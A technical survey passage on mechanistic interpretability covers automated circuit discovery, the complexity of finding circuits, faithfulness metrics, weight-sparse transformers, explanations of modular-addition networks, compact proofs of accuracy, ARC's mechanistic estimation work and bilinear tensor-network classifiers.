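Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated part of that work, the repeated patching, with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, with edges for the connections between them. Working from the output back towards the input, it replaces the activation passing along each edge in turn with the corresponding activation from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the feature the task depends on. If the model's predictions change by less than a threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the edge. The remaining graph is the proposed circuit.

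One test of ACDC used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Trying every subset of the edges would have taken about 10⁹⁶³³ experiments, while ACDC tries each edge once.

ACDC gets this speed by never reconsidering a deletion, so its result can depend on the order in which it visits the edges. Conmy and colleagues saw this happen in one case. ACDC also tends to miss parts that work against the right answer, like the two negative heads in the names circuit, because deleting them looks harmless or even helpful. Its accuracy varied a lot with the task, the threshold and the measure of performance. It outputs only a list of connections, so a person still has to work out what each part does.

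### How hard the search is in the worst case

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that for many versions of the problem, even a cleverer algorithm is very unlikely to find the best circuit reliably. They studied MLPs with single neurons as the parts, and their results also bear on neuron-level searches in transformers, which contain MLPs.

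| What one asks for | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the output on one input | NP-complete |
| The same for all possible inputs | Complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to be harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output on one input | NP-complete |
| The number of circuits that reproduce the output on one input | #P-complete |
| A circuit that works, with one neuron known to be indispensable to it | Polynomial time |
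| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time |

No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Looking for a nearly smallest circuit instead doesn't generally help, because Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of guaranteed approximation. Keeping the network shallow doesn't generally help either, so this difficulty is separate from the growth in the number of paths with depth.

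The problem in the fifth row of the table is easy because one can remove neurons one by one until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit works and needs that neuron, but it may contain any number of useless ones. According to Adolfi and colleagues, ACDC is well suited to finding circuits of this weaker kind, which would explain why it often returns a sensible circuit that is neither the smallest nor reliable on new inputs.

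These are worst-case results, so a problem counts as hard even if it is hard only for some networks. A proof can use networks built for the purpose, which trained networks may not resemble. People routinely solve large instances of other NP-complete problems, such as finding values that satisfy a long logical formula. Adolfi and colleagues note that one can translate the one-input circuit problems into that form and use existing solvers. The problems in the table also require exactly the same output, while researchers usually accept a close match. It is not yet known whether accepting a close match makes the search easier.

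Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large. That evidence seems weak, because the poor results could also come from the methods or from how researchers score the circuits.

### What replaces the missing parts

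The scores depend on choices that look minor. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six such choices, including what to put in place of a removed part and whether to remove parts or connections. It compares seven earlier works, no two of which made the same choices.

The 87% for the names circuit came from replacing whole heads with averages at particular token positions. This method leaves connections between the circuit's heads working, even when those connections are not part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead removed every connection outside the circuit, which matches the original claim more closely, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using activations from a single other sentence instead of averages lowered the score,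 as did removing parts at every token position.

Scores also varied widely between prompts, which the 87% doesn't show. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, because the score is a ratio that becomes very large when the full model barely prefers either name. A circuit can match the model on average even if it is far too strong on some sentences and too weak on others.

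The underlying problem is clearer in a model whose algorithm is known. Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, so the connection seems useless. Replacing it with zeros removes the positions, and the model fails. ACDC had done badly on this model because Conmy and colleagues searched with the first kind of replacement but scored the result against a circuit that assumed the second. When the search and the reference circuit used the same kind of replacement, ACDC and both rival methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

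Both answers are correct, but to different questions. In the names task, an average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to explain which name the model predicts, not why it predicts a name at all. The circuit for a task is therefore well defined only once we specify what the rest of the network can still contribute.

A stricter test replaces activations separately along every path from input to output. Miller and colleagues left it out because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. The test requires listing all the paths, although a search for a single circuit can avoid doing so.

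### Training a model to have small circuits

GPT-2 Small spreads its work over many redundant parts, and nothing in its training discouraged this. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an attempt to train models that are easier to analyze. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They began with nearly all weights in use and lowered the number kept over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes.

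A neuron in a weight-sparse transformer can read from and write to only a few channels, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream. Spreading one concept over hundreds of channels, as superposition does, would take more connections than the model has available. The one dense part is a table of how likely each token is to follow the current one, which is the information the direct path supplies in an attention-only transformer. Storing this information in a separate table avoids using up the model's few nonzero weights.

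Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. In a third, it must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two.

For each task, Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit that still does well. The nodes are single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream, all much finer than whole attention heads. Every node gets an adjustable switch, and a node that is off outputs its average over the training data, whatever the prompt. An optimiser adjusts all the switches together to reduce both the task error and the number of nodes that are on, until it finds the smallest circuit it can for a given error. They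 measure a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights between its nodes.

Circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same error from a dense model that predicts code equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit, the sparse model did badly on the task, so the rest of the network could not fully replace the circuit, unlike in GPT-2 Small with its backup heads.

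Gao and colleagues also considered activation patching, which replaces values with those from a paired prompt, but it gave less satisfying circuits despite better scores. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching can't detect the part of the circuit that copies the name. Replacing values with their average over all the training data removes the name, so the circuit has to supply it. Even so, they say that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard, which would allow replacing an irrelevant node's value with any value it takes in ordinary text.

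### The circuit that closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does the task almost perfectly. For example, if the code so far is `print("hello`, the model has to continue with a double quotation mark.

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP respond. One is positive for either kind of mark and so detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
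2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key. Its query at the last token is always about the same positive number, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value and copies it to the last token, where a positive number raises the score of a double mark and a negative one the score of a single mark.

This account explains the model's behavior on this one task from end to end. Every weight in it has a clear purpose, and only constants are left unexplained. It does simplify by treating the query as constant. Fixing the query across all the training data raised the model's loss by 18% as much as removing it altogether, so the query's variation matters a little on other text.

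The circuit for nested lists is also small, and Gao and colleagues used it to predict errors the model would make. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should therefore make the model predict two closing brackets when only one is needed, and a long nested list should dilute the average until the model no longer predicts two. Both errors occurred in the full model.

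These are favourable cases. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also served other functions.

### The price, and bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that need solid blocks are about 16 times as fast as all the others together. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be nearly as efficient as dense ones.

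Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model with the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

Since nobody will build leading models this way, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' residual streams before every attention block and every MLP. Training rewards accurate translation, and it also rewards hybrids, in which one model runs the first few blocks and the other runs the rest, for matching the dense model's output. Ideally every mixture of sparse and dense blocks would work, but L blocks allow 2^L mixtures,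 which is about 17 million for the 24 blocks of a twelve-layer transformer. They trained only on mixtures that switch between the models once.

To test the bridges, the researchers used a channel in a four-layer sparse model that records whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark. They calculated how the channel's value would change if a double-quoted string had opened with a single mark instead. They then translated that change through a bridge and added it to the activations of a four-layer dense model reading the double-quoted string. The dense model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make a line of code look as if it began with `while`, worked less well.

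Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results suggest that the dense model has a direction for the type of quotation mark and uses it. Mechanistic faithfulness also requires the dense model to compute this direction in the same steps as the sparse model, and the results don't establish that it does.

### Why the circuits don't add up

Even a good circuit for each of 1,000 tasks might not explain most of the network, because circuits overlap and the label a part gets in one task may not fit the next. Most of the name movers in GPT-2 Small also help to continue repeated sequences of random tokens, so "name mover" describes only what they do in one kind of sentence. The induction heads usually predict the next token in a repetition, but in the names circuit they supply a position.

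Sparse training reduces this overlap but doesn't remove it. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The nested-list circuit uses four out of 283. The unused connections presumably do something on other inputs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights, because one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. That could help with the problem of labels, since an explanation of a weight doesn't have to start from one task. But explaining weights individually doesn't show how they work together on a given input.

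The tests have a similar gap. Researchers test a circuit while holding the parts outside it at fixed values. Testing circuits A and B separately in this way reveals little about what happens when both are active, write to the same residual stream and feed the same later layers. With 1,000 circuits there are 499,500 pairs to check, and ordinary text probably activates more than two circuits at a time. The extra sentence about Mary is a small example. It changed what the heads in step 3 attended to, and the description of the circuit doesn't cover the result.

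Researchers would also have to know that the 1,000 tasks were the right ones. They choose tasks that they can state clearly and generate examples for, so they won't find a circuit for a behaviour nobody has thought of. Gao and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to understand a leading model on all its training data, so they suggest training a sparse model with bridges on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal.

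## Small networks explained in full, and the cost of proving it

If a network has only one task, explaining how it does that task explains the whole network. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on a single arithmetic task, for which they can also list every possible input. This work has come closer than any other in the field to explaining a network completely.

### Addition on a circle

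In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7, the remainder when 120 is divided by 113. The model has four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer the rest almost perfectly too.

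The model places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds angles. Let P be the modulus and let w = 2πk/P. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to P − 1 wrap around the circle. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two pairs into the cosine and sine of the sum:

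   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. With k = 1, each number is about 51.4° further round the circle than the one before. The pair for 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and the pair for 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and a sine of (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97, which is where the number 2 sits on the circle. Step 3 then produces these scores, with a second frequency for comparison:

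| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding the second frequency raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With a modulus of 113, any single frequency gives a lead of only 0.0015, so small errors could easily change the model's answer. The model uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the lead is about 2.4.

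### The evidence from weights and ablations

Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and waves of 56 frequencies. Only six of these frequencies have a significant size in the model's embedding, and later parts of the model use five of the six. The matrix that leads from the neurons to the output scores consists almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. When Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' activations along the ten matching directions, they found the cosines and sines of w(a + b) that step 2 requires, which explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

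They then tested the effect of removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores seriously hurt performance, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random (4.73). Replacing the output scores with the formula from step 3 also improved performance. Since the formula outperforms the model, it must leave out part of what the model does, but here that part was only a small residue that slightly hurt performance.

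The account also explained a puzzle about training. The model memorised its training pairs early, but its accuracy on other pairs jumped only after about 10,000 passes through the data. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the circular algorithm had been growing since about pass 1,400. Accuracy jumped later, as training removed the remains of the memorised solution. They hadn't used this training history to work out the algorithm, so the history is a fairly independent check on their account.

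One gap remained, in step 2. Its formulas require multiplication, and a ReLU doesn't multiply. Nanda and colleagues showed that 433 of the 512 neurons behave roughly like products of waves at a single frequency, and that replacing those neurons with the products raised the loss by only 3%. But they did not explain how the MLP turns its inputs into the outputs the algorithm needs.

### A different algorithm for the same sums

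Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to the network can produce a different algorithm. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. The other always attended equally to both numbers, so all it could do before the MLP was average their two points on the circle. The average is

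cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint therefore lies in the direction of half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite. The MLP doubles the angle, and the score for candidate c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the midpoints for each answer lie in a pair of slices of the disc. The right answer still has the highest score, but its lead shrinks when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. With modulus 7 and k = 1, the factor in front is 0.90 for 5 + 4 and 0.22 for 5 + 1.

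Both networks give the right sums, but their scores distinguish them, because only the Pizza's scores depend on the difference between a and b. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the equal-attention network to one of its circles at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The network needs several circles because each compensates for the others' weak spots. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

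So even for addition, an explanation of one trained network may be wrong about another, even when both do the task perfectly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies all these solutions. That would make the explanations easier to relate, but a description general enough to fit every network presumably explains less about what the neurons in any one of them do.

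### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the MLP in a Pizza network doubles the angle. Nearly every neuron uses one frequency w and has a phase φ, the angle by which it shifts the incoming wave. Let θ = w(a + b) be the angle of the sum. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, a neuron outputs roughly ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)), and its weight towards candidate answer c is roughly cos(wc + 2φ). The output weight's phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, which the earlier accounts did not explain.

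The reason is an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − wc), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs. A ReLU cuts off the negative half of a wave, and what is left contains a wave of twice the frequency, which the doubled phases pick out. The network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral with a sum. The neurons' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, and each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve. One formula can therefore replace a list of what hundreds of neurons do. Yip and colleagues found the same pattern in another 150 transformers.

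Zhong and colleagues noticed that the main circles come with extra circles at twice the frequency, but judged that these had little effect on the final answers. According to Yip and colleagues, the doubled frequencies compensate for the Pizza's weakness with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, which makes the network's scores look more like those of a Clock.

To test the account, Yip and colleagues calculated a bound on how far the sum of rectangles could be from the integral. The calculation uses only the phases and weights, so they did not have to run the MLP on every pair of numbers, and it takes time proportional to the number of parameters. They count a bound as meaningful if the guaranteed error is smaller than the quantity being approximated, and their bounds met this standard. The standard is weak, but the bounds hold for all inputs, which ablations can't guarantee.

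### From an explanation to a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations by using them to prove that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. Each proof combines a program that computes a number from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights, this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular model completes the proof for that model. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and a good explanation shortens the proof by showing which cases don't need to be checked separately.

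Gross and colleagues trained 151 attention-only transformers, each with one layer and one head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models do this by attending to large numbers and copying what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4. The order of the numbers and the direct path around the head hardly matter.

The obvious proof makes no use of this explanation and runs the model on all 64⁴ (almost 17 million) sequences. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it reads. To prove that the model is right on 12, 50, 31, 20, for instance, it is enough to check simpler sequences that contain 50, end in 20 and otherwise contain copies of only one other number, either 12 or 31. If the model outputs 50 for all of those, it also outputs 50 for the original sequence. The number of checks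 then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. Getting below the cube requires finding the worst case for different parts of the model separately and using the explanation to show that this weakens the guarantee only a little.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
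| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the correction described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The next step shortens the proof by only another factor of 16 and loses another 25 points.

The correction in the last row shows where such losses come from. Suppose one part of the model adds 10 to a score when the last number is large and subtracts 10 when it is small, while another part does the opposite, so the total is always 0. Looking for the worst case in each part separately gives −10 twice and suggests that the total could be −20, although no single input produces both. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before looking for the worst cases.

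Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely, so guarantees may be a way to grade explanations. They also counted how many free numbers are still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, given what a proof assumes. Brute force leaves about a billion, the cubic proof about 16,000, and the sub-cubic proofs between 4,000 and 8,000. The model has only 8,320 weights, so by this measure even the best explanation leaves about half as many numbers as the model has weights.

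### Errors without a known pattern

Gross and colleagues name "structureless" errors as the main obstacle to shorter proofs. If nobody knows of a pattern in the error an approximation leaves, the proof has to allow for the worst error possible.

Gross and colleagues give the example of a table of how strongly each number attends to each other number. One simple component, the preference for large numbers, is about 620 times as large as the next, so approximating the table by this component alone leaves only a small error. But the table is the product of four smaller matrices, and multiplying them out is slow. They tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification left only a small error, but the bound on the combined effect of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

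A rough calculation shows how such a gap arises when the general error bound is applied inside a single layer. Suppose the four residues are matrices whose entries all have size δ and random signs, multiplied along dimensions of width 32, as in this model. Every entry of their product is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms of size δ⁴. Because the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the sum is typically about 181δ⁴, but someone who knows only the sizes has to allow for 32,768δ⁴. Each further matrix of the same width increases the gap by a factor of about 5.7.

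The choice of method matters even for parts of a network that have a negligible effect on its answers. The direct path is one such part in these models, but when Gross and colleagues approximated it with a standard matrix technique and bounded the remainder crudely, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%. A more careful bound of about the same length guaranteed an accuracy of 63.3%.

In these examples, the compounding comes from the worst-case proof, because the networks' real errors stay small. But the only known way to show that they stay small is to multiply everything out, which is the long calculation the proof was supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why errors in a network fail to compound across layers. If so, the problem lies partly in the networks too, since their good behaviour would depend on many small cancellations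 with no description much shorter than the weights.

More layers would also make such proofs harder because, as Yip and colleagues point out, layers separated by ReLUs cannot be combined into a single matrix. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results for modular addition in transformers with other numbers of layers, but they focused their detailed analysis on the one-layer model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later works on compact proofs, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). A related study listed by the research programme MATS, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, covers a wider family of operations than addition but again uses networks with one hidden layer.

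### Estimates without guarantees

Researchers can drop the demand for a guarantee to test how much of the difficulty comes from it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the work on compact proofs, tries to estimate a network's average output from its weights, with an error that is small on average but has no strict limit. ARC compares this approach with sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the outputs.

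ARC's *Competing with sampling*, which reports on its work in 2025, conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as its weights, that allows an estimate at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The estimate has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it is derived from the network's structure rather than generalised from examples. Suppose an estimator starts with an estimate of 0 for the average output and is then given 100 inputs that all produce 1. Without a structural reason to think that the other inputs are similar, a mechanistic estimator adjusts only for those 100 and still puts the average close to 0, whereas sampling would put it at 1.

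ARC expects only algorithms to be able to read these explanations, so success would not produce an end-to-end account in the sense used here. It would still show whether errors have to accumulate from layer to layer.

By 2025 ARC could match sampling on several problems with random ingredients, such as finding how often a random point satisfies a list of random linear conditions. It also had a promising method for MLPs with random weights, which Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, developed in full. The method never runs the network on an input:

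1. Start with the distribution of the inputs, here independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. At each matrix multiplication, calculate how the means, the variances and the correlations between neurons change.
3. At each ReLU, calculate them again with a formula for nearly bell-shaped distributions. For example, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has a mean of about 0.4σ after a ReLU.
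4. Continue to the last layer and report the mean.

These statistics are the first- and second-order cumulants. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from a bell curve, and tracking them takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate. For a network of width n and fixed depth, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ. With K = 2, the method takes about as much computation as running n samples, but its error is proportional to 1/n² rather than 1/n. At a width of 256 that is a large advantage, though the constants also matter.

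In experiments at that width, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4. Depth therefore still reduces accuracy, but perhaps only mildly. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L layers the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, so doubling the depth would multiply this limit by 2ᴷ. In the worst-case bound, errors can grow exponentially with depth. Nobody knows whether such estimates can match sampling as networks become arbitrarily deep. ARC has since set up a public contest for better algorithms. The contest's networks have 32 layers, according to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*.

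Random weights have no pattern, so these results are good evidence that patternless errors don't have to ruin an estimate. Most of them cancel, and one can predict how much. But not all errors cancel by themselves. When Wu and colleagues left out a correction for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider. The accuracy is also an average over random networks, so the error for a particular network could still be large.

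The method is also useful for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output exceeds a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, the typical error was below 30%. With the same computation, sampling would usually find no such events.

### Trained networks and AlgZoo

The assumption behind the method no longer holds once a network is trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that particular high-order cumulants may become important in a trained network, and a method that tracks only the low orders will miss them. ARC hopes to update an explanation alongside the weights at every step of training, so that the explanation records which cumulants to track. So far, ARC has only a partial solution for trained networks, covering MLPs with two layers of weights where only the second is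 trained.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released after the dispute over ambitious and pragmatic interpretability, shows how much work remains. It is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family consists of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step, so a model that reads ten numbers is about as deep as a ten-layer network.

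| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

ARC's standard for a full explanation is demanding. The surprising facts about the weights that the explanation relies on, plus whatever remains surprising about the model's accuracy, must total no more than the amount of selection that training put into the weights. For the 10-parameter model, ARC checked each of the six regions in which the network is linear. The total was about 40 bits, and the predicted error rate of 1 in 13,000 was very close to the measured one. Checking every region would not work for much deeper models, because they have so many that the explanation would be longer than the weights. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

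In the 432-parameter model, ARC could interpret some of the 16 neurons. Two of them keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of both neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 takes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. If the model reads 3, 7 and 5, neuron 2's values are 0, 3 and 7, and neuron 4's are 3, 4 and 0. Neuron 2 holds the largest number read before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest one exceeds it. Three more neurons use these two to compute the maximum with one of the numbers left out, which helps to identify the second largest.

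The other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC has not explained most of them. It used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade one. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and ARC notes that the approximation error matters increasingly for neurons that build on others. ARC has no estimate of the model's accuracy that competes with sampling, and would consider one a major breakthrough.

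The model is wrong on almost 5% of sequences, and knowing that it compares maxima isn't enough to identify which ones. A person might still be satisfied with that description and object that requiring more is too demanding.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, separates two bets behind the programme. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which Christiano thinks is less likely than not. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

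## A three-layer image classifier built as a tensor network

Several of the difficulties described so far come from the ReLU, which divides the input space into too many regions to list and prevents researchers from multiplying neighbouring layers into one matrix. A small group of researchers therefore trains networks that replace the ReLU with a nonlinearity that ordinary algebra can handle. They decomposed the whole of one such network, a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers.

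### One bilinear layer

The replacement is the bilinear layer, which takes two linear readings of its input and multiplies them element by element:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

W and V are weight matrices, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Often a third matrix then mixes the products. CompInterp, an online tutorial by some of these researchers, explains the advantage over a ReLU layer. If several input features together switch on a ReLU, removing any one of them might switch it off, so the features have to be studied together. A bilinear layer's output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, and the term for each pair doesn't depend on the other inputs.

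A layer with two inputs, a and b, can have the output q = (2a)(b) = 2ab. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) describes each output by an interaction matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the weight on the product of inputs i and j. For q, this matrix has a 2 in row 1, column 2, and zeros elsewhere. Since ab = ba, splitting the 2 equally between that entry and the one in row 2, column 1 makes the matrix symmetric, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), without changing the output.

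A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that the matrix only stretches or flips. Measured along these directions, the input no longer produces any mixed products, and the output is a weighted sum of squares:

output = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

For q, the eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, and their eigenvalues λ are 1 and −1. This gives 2ab = ½(a + b)² − ½(a − b)². The rewriting is exact and requires only the network's weights, not a dataset. The size of each λ shows how much its direction matters, so one can drop directions whose λ is close to zero.

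Pearce and colleagues applied this to a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits. For the digit 5, all but a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were close to zero. The first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative ones respond to marks that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. When they trained the network without added noise, the eigenvectors emphasised stray pixels, so the overfitting was visible in the weights.

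Pearce and colleagues also tried another researcher's puzzle, in which a network answers "true" if an image resembles a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. People who solved the original puzzle needed the training data and a hint. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, the leading eigenvector was a picture of the target. A picture and its negative give readings with opposite signs, and squaring makes both positive, which is why the negative counts too. As a test by intervention, they used the digit classifier's eigenvectors to construct patterns that make it misread images, without running the classifier.

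### What a second layer does to this

The analysis starts from an output whose meaning we know, such as "this is a 5". In a deeper network, most layers feed other layers, and their outputs have no such labels. For those layers, Pearce and colleagues take output directions from sparse autoencoders, which learn features from a model's activations on a dataset. The explanation therefore no longer comes from the weights alone.

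One could try to work backwards from the labelled output at the end. A network with two inputs and two layers is small enough to do by hand. Let the first layer compute

p = (a + b)(a − b) = a² − b²

q = (2a)(b) = 2ab

and let the second layer square both and add them up:

r = p·p + q·q = (a² − b²)² + (2ab)² = a⁴ + 2a²b² + b⁴

With a = 3 and b = 1, p is 8, q is 6 and r is 100. The first layer produces terms of degree 2 and the second, terms of degree 4. Each further layer doubles the degree, so L layers give polynomials of degree up to 2^L, which is 8 for three layers and 4,096 for twelve.

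A correct account of one layer can also mislead. In this example, r equals (a² + b²)², so the output depends only on how far the point (a, b) is from the origin. Someone who studied only the first layer would find a difference of squares, p, and a product, q, neither of which suggests distance. The dependence on distance appears when p² and q² are added, because the −2a²b² from p² and the 4a²b² from q² combine into 2a²b².

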